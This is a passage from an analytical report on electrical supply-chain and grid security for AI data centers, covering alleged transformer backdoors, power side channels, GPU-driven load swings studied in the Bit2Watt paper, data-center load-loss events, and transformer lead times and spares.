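The strongest support for a backdoor came in July 2021 from Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council. He said the laboratory had found hardware that "had the ability for somebody in China to switch it off", according to Industrial Cyber's *Chinese transformers in critical electric sector confirmed by two US administrations*. Saddler might well have learned this in his job at the council. But he was describing the seized transformer, whereas Weiss told CBN that the backdoor was in an earlier one, so their accounts do not corroborate each other.

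*Chinese Transformer Threat Now Confirmed by Two Administrations*, by the grid security campaigner Michael Mabee, counts a US intelligence assessment as the second confirmation, but it is weaker than the first. The assessment says that China's position as a leading supplier of advanced grid components creates "cyber vulnerability risks". That is a reasonable judgment about dependence on a rival, but it doesn't mention a backdoor.

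The claim has since spread to more authoritative publications. Culler and colleagues refer to "the discovery of backdoor electronics in Chinese transformers" and cite a 2021 journal article. A 2025 Anthropic report mentions backdoors "periodically identified" in Chinese energy components. The U.S. government, which examined the transformer, is more careful. President Trump's August 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), warns only that foreign equipment "might have" digital backdoors.

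Officials probably suspected the Colorado transformer, and one former official says the laboratory confirmed the suspicion. Neither the government nor the laboratory appears to have published findings that an outside engineer could check. A backdoor in at least one transformer is plausible, but Harris and Harris go too far in calling it known.

### The Chinese transformers at Colossus

xAI bought a large number of Chinese transformers for its Colossus data center in Memphis. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* found customs records of at least eight shipments since October 2024, with a total weight of 2,218 metric tons. The importer was the xAI affiliate that manages the site. xAI did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

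The article reports no sign of tampering. Its main evidence that the transformers might be dangerous is the statement by Harris and Harris, which traces back to Weiss. It also cites the seizure of the Colorado transformer and the Reuters report on inverters.

The customs records suggest that most of the transformers are fairly small. The 1,069 packages shipped averaged about two metric tons each, while the seized transformer weighed about 227 metric tons. Some packages may have held parts of larger units, and some transformers were rated above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, enough for roughly 10 MW of load. But many were probably the medium-sized units that feed individual halls, in which case losing one would stop part of the site.

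The transformers' weight and capacity don't show how much software came with them. A plain oil-filled transformer has nothing for a hacker to control. Networked monitors or automatic voltage control would add exposure, but the customs descriptions don't show whether the transformers have either. xAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing who made the monitoring equipment and whether anyone outside the company can connect to it. xAI has also bought from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean supplier that makes some of its parts in the United States, so it doesn't depend wholly on Chinese suppliers.

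### What owners can do

An inventory of components is the usual starting point. A software bill of materials lists a product's programs, and a hardware bill of materials lists its parts. When researchers announce a flaw, the owner can use these lists to check which machines contain it. But the manufacturer writes the lists, so an undocumented radio won't be on them. Culler and colleagues add that some companies sell other manufacturers' products under their own brand, which can hide where a part came from. An inspector can still compare the inventory with what is inside the case.

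To protect the firmware, the manufacturer attaches a cryptographic signature to each update, and the device rejects any update without a valid one. Some of the APC units in the 2022 case did not properly check where an update came from. Even a working check does not stop a malicious update from the manufacturer itself, a government that can give it orders, or a thief who has stolen its signing key.

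Cutting remote access removes an outsider's easiest route in and limits what the manufacturer can do. Engineers then have to travel to the site to diagnose faults, and staff have to install updates by hand. If staff delay updates, known flaws stay open longer. A compromise is to let machines send readings out but accept no commands, and to open a supervised connection only during a repair. None of these measures blocks a hidden radio, though an inspector may be able to detect it when it transmits.

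Inspection works best on equipment that an owner buys in bulk. If one unit in ten contains a hidden device, taking apart 29 randomly chosen units gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the rate is one in a hundred, the owner has to take apart about 300 for the same chance. Sampling doesn't work for a large custom transformer because no other unit is quite like it, so inspectors have to examine the one the owner plans to use.

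Even a thorough inspection can miss something. Harris and Harris say that screening is not enough against a state that controls major parts of the supply chain, and a former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control everything from mining to installation. No AI company can do that, and it would take a country many years, so the official's standard is a poor guide to what a data center should buy next year.

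Trusted sourcing means buying from companies that a hostile government can't compel. It makes a deliberate backdoor less likely but does little to prevent accidental flaws. Schneider Electric is French, and its UPS units still had serious flaws. A supplier's nationality may also reveal little about who wrote the code. Inside Energy & Environment's *The Electric Grid's ICTS Moment* (2026), a lawyers' article about the August order, gives the example of a data center battery whose firmware was developed by the supplier's subsidiary in a restricted country. The operator may never have dealt with that subsidiary.

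Engineers can also limit what compromised software can do. Idaho National Laboratory promotes this approach under the name Cyber-Informed Engineering. A battery might have a temperature cutoff that works without software, or a transformer might have an un-networked protective relay from another manufacturer. These measures work against both accidental flaws and backdoors, so the owner doesn't need to know which is present. They are much easier to include in a new campus than to add to one already running.

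### Replace everything, or rank the risks

The simplest policy would be to remove all equipment made in countries the United States distrusts. The August order allows the energy secretary to require the isolation or replacement of installed equipment, after considering reliability and the supply of secure alternatives. The order covers UPS units and backup generators as well as transformers, batteries and inverters.

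Factory capacity is a bigger obstacle to replacing transformers than money. CBN News reported more than 200 large Chinese transformers on the American grid, and Culler and colleagues give a price of $2 million to $10 million for a custom unit. Replacing 200 would cost between $400 million and $2 billion before installation, at most a twentieth of the price of a one-gigawatt AI campus. Siemens Energy plans to make 57 large power transformers a year at a plant in North Carolina by 2027. Two hundred replacements would take the plant's entire output for three and a half years, while utilities and data centers were also waiting for new transformers.

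*Electrotech Moneyball* (2026), from the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, proposes ranking technologies by how soon they will become hard to replace, how much risk they could spread to other systems, and how much making them in the United States would help other American industries. It measures risk mainly by how "smart" a component is, meaning how much it communicates and controls. For example, it counts the system that manages thousands of battery cells as "smart" and an individual cell as "dumb".

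The paper sorts components into three tiers. The United States would keep tight domestic control of the most consequential ones, buy the next group from trusted allies, and continue to buy simple hardware from anywhere, with safeguards. Secure control systems in the top tier would work as "firebreaks" that keep a problem in one component from spreading. The paper argues against a blanket restriction on Chinese components on the grounds that it would slow construction of the grid.

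This is the better approach for most equipment, because it concentrates inspectors and factories on the machines where tampering could do the most harm. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that companies in the power industry want something similar. They support the order's aim but want restrictions based on what equipment does rather than where it comes from. They also have a commercial interest in cheap imports, though this does not make their argument wrong.

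The Reuters report shows a weakness in the ranking. A hidden radio turns a simple component into a connected one, so an owner can't rely on the catalog to assign its tier, and the cheap, "dumb" tier still needs some inspection. The tiers will also change as solid-state transformers, which depend on firmware, become common.

For a frontier campus, the ranking suggests starting with the controllers for the UPS, large batteries, generators and switchgear, because they can stop a whole hall or power plant. Server management controllers belong in the same group because they may also give access to data. A Chinese-made transformer with no electronics is a lower priority. If a Chinese-made transformer has a networked monitor, the owner can often disconnect or replace just the monitor.

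### What power consumption reveals

Power equipment can also leak information about the computers it supplies, because a chip's power use varies slightly with the operations it performs. In 1999, Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that power measurements could reveal the secret keys in smart cards. In 2019, Lejla Batina and colleagues reconstructed small neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the simple chips running them. In 2020, Moritz Lipp and colleagues recovered keys from Intel processors using the power readings that the chips made available to software, and Intel restricted access to those readings.

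These experiments targeted single chips, using equipment close by or software running on the same machine. A frontier model runs on thousands of chips, and a meter at the substation records only their total consumption. That may be enough to tell training from inference, as the load patterns mentioned earlier suggest, and perhaps when a long training run starts or stops. A rival might find this information useful, but it falls far short of stealing the model.

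A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains eight trillion bits. A power meter that takes one 16-bit reading a second produces about 500 million bits a year. Even if every bit of every reading revealed one bit of the model, which is impossible in practice, copying the model would take about 16,000 years.

The limit is weaker inside the building, where power distribution units and server management controllers can measure single racks or servers. A thousand sensors taking a thousand readings a second would produce as much data in six days as the substation meter would in 16,000 years. Most of that data would be noise or repetition, and no one appears to have shown that a frontier model can be stolen this way. Operators should still treat detailed power readings as confidential and give utilities and manufacturers only the totals they need.

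Harris and Harris note that RAND's recommendations for SL5, its highest security level, include adding noise and time delays to disguise what the hardware is doing. Batteries that smooth a data center's load would also hide some of the load pattern from the utility, but sensors between the batteries and the chips could still record it.

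## AI workloads that disturb their own power supply

A training run can unintentionally strain the equipment that powers it, because thousands of chips raise and lower their power use at the same time. In July 2026, researchers at Zhejiang University in China argued that a cloud customer could cause such swings on purpose.

### Why a whole site's load swings

Because the chips in a training run work in lockstep, many of them pause together to exchange results or save a checkpoint. Mughees and colleagues report that these pauses can cut a site's power draw from near its maximum toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent within seconds, and that the draw recovers just as quickly. At a site with one gigawatt of computing, power draw could therefore fall by as much as 750 MW and rise again, unless batteries or other equipment smoothed the change.

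A city's demand is steadier because millions of customers switch things on and off at different times, and most of the variation cancels out. Suppose the power draw of each of 100,000 chips varies by about 300 watts. If the chips vary independently, their total draw typically varies by 300 × √100,000 watts, or about 95 kilowatts. If they all vary together, it varies by 30 megawatts, more than 300 times as much.

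Inference is less synchronized than training, and its load mostly follows users' daily and weekly habits. But an operator can't postpone a user's request, whereas the pauses in a training run are predictable and the software can change them.

Repeated swings in load can be worse than a single large one. Power grids have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can build up an oscillation. The power equipment can also start an oscillation by itself. Mughees and colleagues describe one near a cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia that lasted nearly two hours and caused visible voltage flicker. The utility, Dominion Energy, traced it to a single campus. The likely source was the control loop of a UPS or a similar converter, rather than the computing work.

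### Why data centers leave the grid together

A short circuit on a transmission line makes the voltage dip across the surrounding area until breakers isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Equipment in every nearby data center detects the dip and moves the load to backup power. This protects the computers, but the grid loses many large customers at once.

How a data center returns to grid power after a voltage dip depends on its equipment, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. A battery UPS usually returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. A diesel rotary UPS starts its engine and typically stays on it until staff switch back by hand. Some data centers also have controls that move them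 to backup power after repeated dips and keep them there until someone reconnects them.

All three kinds of equipment contributed to the Northern Virginia event of 10 July 2024, which began when a surge protector failed on a transmission line. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, which caused six brief faults in 82 seconds. Roughly 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid, and about 1,260 MW of it stayed disconnected for hours.

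Generators can't reduce their output instantly, so a sudden loss of load pushes up the grid's frequency. Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines. In the 2024 incident, the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz (normal is 60) and settled in about four minutes. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level. NERC was concerned mainly because engineers had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for the sudden loss of so many customers.

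A much larger loss of load followed on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from Dominion and PJM, the regional grid operator. A wire pulled free of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to leave the grid about a minute later. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, or 3.8 percent of PJM's load at the time.

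PJM restored the balance within nine minutes (NERC's standards allow 30), and the customers were back on the grid within half an hour. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "too sensitive" to voltage and should have stayed connected.

| Date | Region | Load lost | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | West Texas | More than 1,500 MW | About 400 facilities, including oil and gas sites |
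| January 2023 to September 2025 | Texas | More than 100 MW in each of 26 events | Cryptocurrency sites |
| July 2024 | Northern Virginia | About 1,500 MW | Most of it stayed off for hours |
| February 2025 | Virginia | About 1,500 MW, or 1,800 MW by NERC's count | Followed a transmission fault |
| July 2026 | Northern Virginia | About 3,800 MW | Two waves; back within 30 minutes |

The Texas figures come from Mughees and colleagues. Utility Dive reports NERC's higher count for February 2025, which appears to describe the same event as PJM's figure. It also reports a separate loss of 428 MW that month. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC counted two data center losses above 1,000 MW during 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

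Investigators blamed failed equipment for both the 2024 and 2026 events, but data centers would react the same way to a deliberately damaged line. In 2024 the lost load was spread over about 60 connection points, whereas the largest planned AI campuses could each disconnect as much load. One faulty setting, or one intruder in a campus's control system, might then cause a loss of that size.

### What Bit2Watt measured and what it simulated

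*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) studies a malicious customer who rents GPUs and uses them to make the power supply unstable. The customer only needs to be able to run programs and choose when they start and stop, which any customer can do without a stolen password or access to the electrical equipment. The paper assumes that one customer can obtain many GPUs, for instance through a corporate account. It focuses mostly on places that get much of their power from solar panels, because solar inverters respond to disturbances differently from large spinning generators.

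The experiments on real hardware were small. The researchers tested six Nvidia GPU models and made a single chip's power draw swing by roughly 100 to 350 watts, far faster than ordinary data center meters can record. Four of the six were consumer graphics cards, and the two data center models, the V100 and A100, are several generations old.

In a server room with about 100 GPUs, the researchers also changed the supply voltage by more than 10 percent, and power consumption changed by only about 1 percent. The equipment compensates for a lower voltage by drawing more current, which tends to pull the voltage down further. Computing loads have this weakness whether or not anyone attacks them.

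The most complete test used an 8-kilowatt model grid with six GPUs, household appliances, a small UPS and a simulated solar supply. The GPUs' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation in power draw. But the UPS converted some of the disturbance into slower distortion and passed it toward the grid, and the ripple in the UPS's internal voltage rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above a recommended limit. The disturbance degraded power quality but did not cause a shutdown, and the model grid was 125,000 times smaller than a one-gigawatt campus.

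All the severe results came from simulations. In a simulated 1 MW local network with 90 percent solar power, 1,000 GPUs changing their power draw in perfect synchrony raised the distortion of the current to 46.8 percent, against a guideline of 13 percent. For the same useful current, a distortion of D multiplies the heat in a wire by about 1 + D², so the wires would produce about 22 percent more heat. Equipment running near its limits might overheat or switch off, but a well-cooled cable with spare capacity would probably tolerate the extra heat.

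The same simulation gave a damping ratio of −0.27. A negative ratio means that a disturbance grows until something trips or breaks. Mughees and colleagues got a milder result when they modeled a one-gigawatt data center on progressively weaker grids. The damping ratio fell from 0.227 to 0.150, but it stayed positive in every case that met normal operating limits, which means that disturbances died away. Their model is closer in scale to a frontier campus, but it didn't include an attack, so the two results don't contradict each other.

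Ji and colleagues also simulated a blackout on a model of the European grid. A disturbance equal to 2 percent of the load spread through 13 stages, disconnected 1,238 lines and cut off 81 percent of demand. This result is hard to take as a forecast, because PJM lost 3.8 percent of its load in July 2026 without a similar cascade. The comparison is imperfect, since the larger grid around PJM supported it and a sudden loss of load is a different disturbance from the simulated one.

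The paper makes a good case that an ordinary user can control a chip's power use quickly enough to disturb nearby equipment, but it does not show that a customer could shut down a commercial data center. Its large simulations assume that every GPU's power use swings at exactly the same moment. The paper calls this the worst case and acknowledges that perfect timing is difficult.

### Customers, insiders and schedulers

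A frontier lab's main training cluster usually has no outside customers. At Abilene, for example, OpenAI is the only company training models on Oracle's machines, as far as anyone has announced. People who use a lab's finished models send requests rather than programs, so they have much less control over the chips than the customer in Bit2Watt.

Size also protects a large campus. In the simulated network, the malicious GPUs accounted for about a quarter of the load. The same share of a one-gigawatt campus would be 250 MW, or about 190,000 GPUs at the 1.3 kW per GPU in Newkirk and colleagues' design. Renting them at $2.40 an hour each would cost more than $450,000 an hour, and no cloud company is likely to have that many free for a new customer. A customer could disturb a single UPS with far fewer GPUs if they all shared it, so damage to part of a rented hall is more plausible than a blackout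 of the campus.

Labs also rent smaller clusters for research and inference, sometimes in buildings with other customers whose workloads could disturb the shared power supply. A lab can reduce this risk by asking for a separate electrical supply, or at least by finding out who shares its UPS.

An insider who can change a lab's training code, or an intruder who takes over its job scheduler (the software that assigns work to chips), would be far more dangerous than a customer. Either may control the whole cluster at once, and the chips are already synchronized, which removes the main difficulty for the customer in Bit2Watt. But such an attacker could also delete checkpoints or try to steal the model. Disturbing the power supply would appeal mainly to someone who wanted to wear out hardware or make sabotage look like an engineering problem. A lab that protects its scheduler against theft and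 tampering already has much of the protection it needs against this attack.

On-site solar power adds another possible target. Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, simulated a data center with its own solar panels and batteries. Frequency at the inverters swung by more than 20 percent of its normal value, whereas in July 2026 it rose by only 0.15 percent across the grid. At a real site, protection equipment would shut the system down long before frequency swung that far, so the attack would cause an outage. But the simulated attacker had to both manipulate the demand for computing and tamper with the inverters' controls. Secure inverters would therefore defeat this attack even if the lab could not control what its users asked for.

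### Smoothing the load

Software can fill the pauses in training with unnecessary calculations so that power never falls far. This method is quick to install but wastes electricity. If pauses take up 10 percent of the time and the filler raises power during them from 25 to 85 percent of the maximum, a one-gigawatt site uses an average of 60 MW on filler. Operators can also stagger the start of large jobs, or have the chips raise and lower their power gradually. Ji and colleagues mention joint work by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia that combines software, power smoothing in the GPU and energy storage in the rack.

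Filler calculations can smooth out accidental power swings, but they protect poorly against malicious code because whoever controls the training program can remove them. A limit that the data center operator enforces in the GPU's firmware is safer, provided that customers can't change it. The operator could also cap how many GPUs one customer can start at once, which would make honest customers wait briefly.

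Batteries and capacitors can smooth power swings whatever their cause. Capacitors store less energy than batteries but can release it faster. Holding a 750 MW swing at its midpoint takes 375 MW of storage power. If each half of the swing lasts two seconds, the storage needs to hold only about 0.2 MWh, less than a thousandth of the capacity of a standard 60 MW, four-hour battery, but the site would need seven of those batteries to supply the power. Capacitors therefore suit the fastest swings, and batteries suit slower ones. Mughees and colleagues recommend matching each disturbance to equipment that responds at a similar speed. The UPS in the Bit2Watt experiment shows what can go wrong when the speeds don't match.

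Utilities can limit how fast a customer's load may change. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert to the industry, asks grid planners to collect each site's maximum rate of change in megawatts per minute. Under a limit of 100 MW a minute, a 750 MW change would take seven and a half minutes. A per-minute limit does little about swings that rise and fall within seconds, so a useful contract would limit those too. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that the swings and sudden losses it has observed leave operators little or no time to respond, which is a strong argument for automatic limits.

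The remedy for simultaneous load loss is ride-through, which means staying connected through a brief voltage dip. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC paper recommends the Texas grid's new ride-through rule as a starting point for the whole continent, though NERC does not expect to set a binding minimum before 2027. Wind and solar farms once had the same problem, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Data center owners reasonably worry that staying connected could expose expensive computers to bad power. An online UPS can shield the computers, but the owner has to set it to return to the grid promptly and make sure the cooling equipment can also tolerate the dip.

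Ride-through probably improves security more than any other reliability measure. If data centers stay connected when a line fails, a saboteur can no longer force gigawatts of load off the grid by damaging one line.

Monitoring is a weaker defense. Ji and colleagues found that ordinary power readings gave only limited warning of their attack because they average over too long a period, and that hiding the attack inside a normal training job made it harder to detect. Dedicated electrical sensors did much better. The fault recorders that NERC wants utilities to install at large sites would help investigators trace a disturbance to its source, whether a bad setting or a malicious customer. But faster readings also reveal more about the computing, so whoever holds them should keep them confidential.

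## Spare parts and replacement equipment as leverage

A data center that loses a large transformer can't fully recover until a factory builds another or someone provides a spare. According to HSToday, utilities usually recover from storms within days or weeks because storms mostly damage lines and small pole-mounted transformers. Large transformers and turbines take much longer to replace. A government that controls the factory could prolong such an outage, or delay a new campus, without touching anything on the site.

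### Why replacements take so long

A transformer consists of insulated coils around a core of special silicon steel. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American energy research group RMI, reports that the United States has only two commercial suppliers of this steel. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck for distribution transformers, the small units near homes, shops and factories. American manufacturers import between half and three-quarters of the cores, and one company provides 95 percent of the steel for the rest.

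Custom design slows production further. American utilities use more than 80,000 types of transformer, RMI says, so a factory can rarely build a large one before it has a buyer. Utilities also prefer suppliers they have already approved, which makes it hard for a new factory to win orders. Manufacturers have been cautious about expanding because skilled workers are hard to find and earlier booms ended badly.

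Power Magazine reports that since 2019 US demand has grown by 116 percent for substation power transformers and by 274 percent for generator step-up units, which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* that suppliers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled. Buyers have little power to bargain over price or delivery when manufacturers' order books are full.

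| Equipment | Wait for an American buyer | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Mid-2025 |
| Generator step-up transformers | 144 weeks on average | Mid-2025 |
| Distribution transformers | 30 weeks | Mid-2025 |
| High-voltage breakers | 6 months to 5.5 years | 2024 |
| Gas turbines | 4 to 7 years | 2026 |

The first two figures come from a Wood Mackenzie survey that Power Magazine cites, and the third from the Congressional Research Service. The turbine figure is the one Newkirk and colleagues use. The breaker figure, from Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times*, is the least reliable because its range is very wide and the publisher sells market reports.

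Other estimates of the wait for transformers vary with the size of the unit. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts it at more than a year for most power transformers and more than two for the largest. RMI says buyers of large ones may wait up to four years, and Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* cites an estimate of up to five. NAESB, a standards body for the energy industry, says testing and buying new or replacement equipment can take up to ten years, but that figure covers many kinds of grid equipment.

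Sources also disagree about lead times before 2020. Tom's Hardware says high-power transformers took 24 to 30 months, while Virtue Market Research gives 24 to 30 weeks for 2019. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. That fits the figure in weeks much better, so someone probably confused the units.

Any of these waits is a problem for an AI company that expects to build a data center in under 18 months. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that close to half of the American data centers planned for 2026 will be delayed or canceled, with shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries among the main reasons. Electrical equipment makes up less than a tenth of a data center's cost, but one missing item can delay the rest of the project.

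### Which equipment each campus depends on

RAND's June 2026 study examines the electrical equipment that AI data centers need, how vulnerable its supply is, and how this affects the American grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. More than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, according to the study, and trouble getting equipment can slow the projects meant to prevent them. The study covers front-of-the-meter, behind-the-meter and bridge power. Judging by the lead times, each appears to have a different weak point.

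A campus that buys its power from the grid depends most on large power transformers and high-voltage breakers, and it may have only a few of each. The utility often owns some of them, so the campus may also depend on the utility's place in the manufacturers' queue and on which customer the utility gives a spare.

Behind-the-meter generation adds turbines or engines, and often large batteries. A plant that also exports power to the grid needs step-up transformers, which have an even longer average wait than other power transformers. Turbines are even scarcer. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* estimates that manufacturers can deliver about 10 GW of gas turbines a year to the United States, while 14 utilities alone have committed to building 64 GW. The utilities' plans would take up more than six years of deliveries, not counting any turbines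 that data centers buy for themselves.

Bridge power mostly uses smaller, more standard generators, which an owner can move between sites or sometimes rent, so a broken unit is easier to replace. But if a campus's permanent transformer arrives three years late, the campus has to run its temporary plant for three extra years, which takes more spare parts and maintenance.

Small transformers inside a campus are less of a concern than the large ones at its substation. Federal rules define a distribution transformer as one rated at no more than 5,000 kilovolt-amperes, enough for about 5 MW. A one-gigawatt campus would need at least 200 of them, so losing one would stop no more than about half a percent of the computing. A large power transformer at the substation might carry 20 or more times as much power.

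### How much comes from China

The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers and half of its distribution transformers, according to *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) by the Climate Leadership Council, a Washington policy group. The Congressional Research Service puts the share for distribution transformers at 25 to 30 percent. Most of the imports come from friendly countries, so neither figure is a good measure of US dependence on China. Mexico alone provides 34 percent of US transformer imports by value.

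Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) gives China's share of American imports in the year to June 2026.

| Equipment | China's share by value | Other large suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 3% | South Korea, Mexico and Canada, 48% together |
| High-voltage breakers | Under 1% | South Korea, Mexico and Canada, 74% together |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 50% | South Korea 15%, Japan 13% |

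Other published figures look much more alarming. Tom's Hardware cites Bloomberg's finding that China's share is close to 30 percent in certain categories of transformer and switchgear. It also reports that imports of Chinese high-power transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. These figures can be consistent with a 3 percent share of total value if most of the Chinese units are cheap, or if China is strong in only a few categories. The customs records for xAI's transformers, which averaged about two metric tons per package, fit this explanation.

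Culler and colleagues say that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 percent of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems. This is a share of production, not of American imports, and the listed components don't include large transformers. The leading makers of large gas turbines are American, European and Japanese.

AI companies may depend on China more than the national averages suggest. In Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, analyst Ben Boucher says that American utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since the first federal restrictions in 2020, while data centers have bought Chinese transformers to shorten their waits. He says these purchases include transformers above 100 megavolt-amperes (enough for roughly 100 MW of load), the size range with the worst shortage.

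The United States as a whole clearly depends on China for batteries, since no other country could quickly replace half of American battery imports. China therefore probably has more leverage over American data centers through batteries than through transformers, although transformers get most of the attention.

### Four ways to withhold equipment

The most visible method is an export control, which requires manufacturers to get their government's permission to ship. China has repeatedly used export controls on minerals. According to the Climate Leadership Council, after China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, shipments to the United States fell sharply and some American production lines were disrupted. China made 94 percent of the world's permanent magnets in 2024, so buyers had almost no other suppliers.

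In October 2025 China tried to control certain goods made in other countries from Chinese-processed rare earths. It has since paused those rules, but similar rules for transformers could cover a unit built in South Korea or Mexico if it contained Chinese steel or parts. A buyer who switches to a supplier in a friendly country may therefore still be subject to Chinese controls.

A government can also keep exports legal but process the licenses slowly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in *Power Surge* (2025) that companies in North America, Europe and Asia faced growing delays and demands for sensitive data when they applied for Chinese minerals in 2025. A similar review for power equipment could delay a campus and give the exporting government information about it, since the buyer might have to say where the equipment was going and what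 it would power.

Diversion does not depend on export licensing. Chinese factories could serve Chinese data centers first, either on the government's instructions or because those customers paid more. This would delay an American lab while speeding up its competitors. The lab might solve the problem by offering a higher price if the factories were favoring better-paying customers, but probably not if they were following government instructions.

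The last method is for a manufacturer to stop sending technicians, spare circuit boards or firmware updates for equipment that is already running. A plain transformer might run for decades without any of these, but a large battery needs working control software, and its owner may be unable to fix a fault without the manufacturer's help. Units would gradually go out of service, one after another.

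American policy can produce the same result. The August 2026 order in the Federal Register covers maintenance services and remote access as well as hardware, and it lets the energy secretary set conditions on servicing or updating foreign equipment already installed. A decision in Washington could therefore end support for a data center's Chinese batteries.

If China withheld equipment, it would lose sales, and foreign customers would start looking for other suppliers even if the restriction lasted only a few weeks. Threatening to withhold equipment may therefore be more useful than doing it. China could still expect to keep most of its battery market for several years, because customers have few alternatives. It sells almost no breakers to American customers, so it has little supply to withhold.

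### A forecast of mysterious delays

Harris and Harris predicted in April 2025 that waits for Chinese generators, transformers and other data center parts would "start to lengthen mysteriously". They argued that China, which had just announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure, would be unlikely to supply American labs ahead of its own projects. They added that if China were clever, it would never announce this policy, and American buyers would blame the delays on high demand, competing bids for rush orders or shipping problems.

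The evidence since then mostly suggests otherwise. Imports of Chinese transformers kept rising in 2025, and Wood Mackenzie found in August 2026 that data centers were still using Chinese suppliers to get equipment sooner. Waits for Chinese equipment may have grown while remaining shorter than other suppliers', but buyers trying to avoid unexplained delays would probably not have kept choosing China.

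Average lead times aren't enough to answer the question. They more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, before the forecast, and have changed little since, but China provides only about 3 percent of transformer imports by value. If its share of orders is similar, doubling the wait for every Chinese transformer would raise a 128-week average by about four weeks, which could easily go unnoticed.

A better test would compare delivery times for similar orders. In an ordinary shortage, all of a Chinese factory's customers should wait longer. If the factory kept delivering on time to Chinese data centers and European buyers while American AI companies waited longer for the same designs, that would suggest discrimination. It would still not prove that the government had ordered the delays, because the American buyers might have paid less or asked for more changes.

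The comparison would need a lot of data. Suppose waits for similar orders typically vary by 30 weeks either side of the average, and a secret policy adds 10 weeks for American AI companies. An analyst would need about 140 orders from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the delay at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the policy added 30 weeks, about 16 orders from each would be enough. No single lab is likely to buy 140 similar large transformers, but an industry group that collected confidential delivery records from many buyers could run the test.

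The forecast is also hard to disprove because the deliberate delays it describes would look like ordinary ones, so almost any late delivery could seem to confirm it. A government that wants to act on the suspicion should decide in advance what pattern of deliveries would count as evidence against it.

The well-documented Chinese export restrictions concern minerals and magnets. The Climate Leadership Council says only that transformer supply chains "could face the same vulnerabilities", and the delays Harris and Harris describe are predictions. The nearest public case in power equipment is probably from October 2025, when China's commerce ministry announced license requirements for some high-energy lithium-ion batteries and battery materials. It suspended the requirements the next month. Other cases may have gone unreported, because a company that depends on a supplier has good reason not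 to accuse it in public.

### Shortage is the larger problem today

Market forces explain nearly all of the current delay. Demand doubled or tripled within a few years, and factories could not keep up. The pandemic had already severely disrupted transformer manufacturing, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council of industry leaders that advises the president. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the American supply of power transformers will fall 15 percent short of demand in 2026, which is still a serious deficit but half of what it estimated for 2025.

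Restrictions meant to prevent coercion could make the shortage worse. Wood Mackenzie estimates from imports since the start of 2025 that the August order might affect more than $22 billion of equipment. Chi (2026), in *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs*, quotes Chinese experts who say the United States is banning equipment its own industry needs. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, but American suppliers and customers have made similar complaints. The article also cites a January 2026 analysis by the US Department of Energy that found no evidence of malicious communication equipment in about 30 Chinese-made inverters.

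The shortage makes coercion more effective. If factories in South Korea and Mexico had spare capacity, a buyer would lose some money and a few months when China refused to deliver. When every factory has orders for the next two years, the buyer goes to the back of the queue. A policy that shortens the queue therefore reduces China's leverage, even if the government adopted it for other reasons.

### How many spares are enough

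Suppose a company owns 50 similar transformers, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. The company should expect 0.5 failures during a one-year wait for a replacement and 1.5 during a three-year wait.

A single spare is too few if two or more transformers fail before a replacement arrives. When failures are rare and independent of each other, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. With λ expected failures, the chance of two or more is

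1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

The chance that one spare will not be enough is about 9 percent if a replacement takes one year to arrive and 44 percent if it takes three, even though the transformers are equally reliable in both cases.

| Spares held | Chance of running out, one-year wait | Three-year wait | Five-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 44% | 71% |
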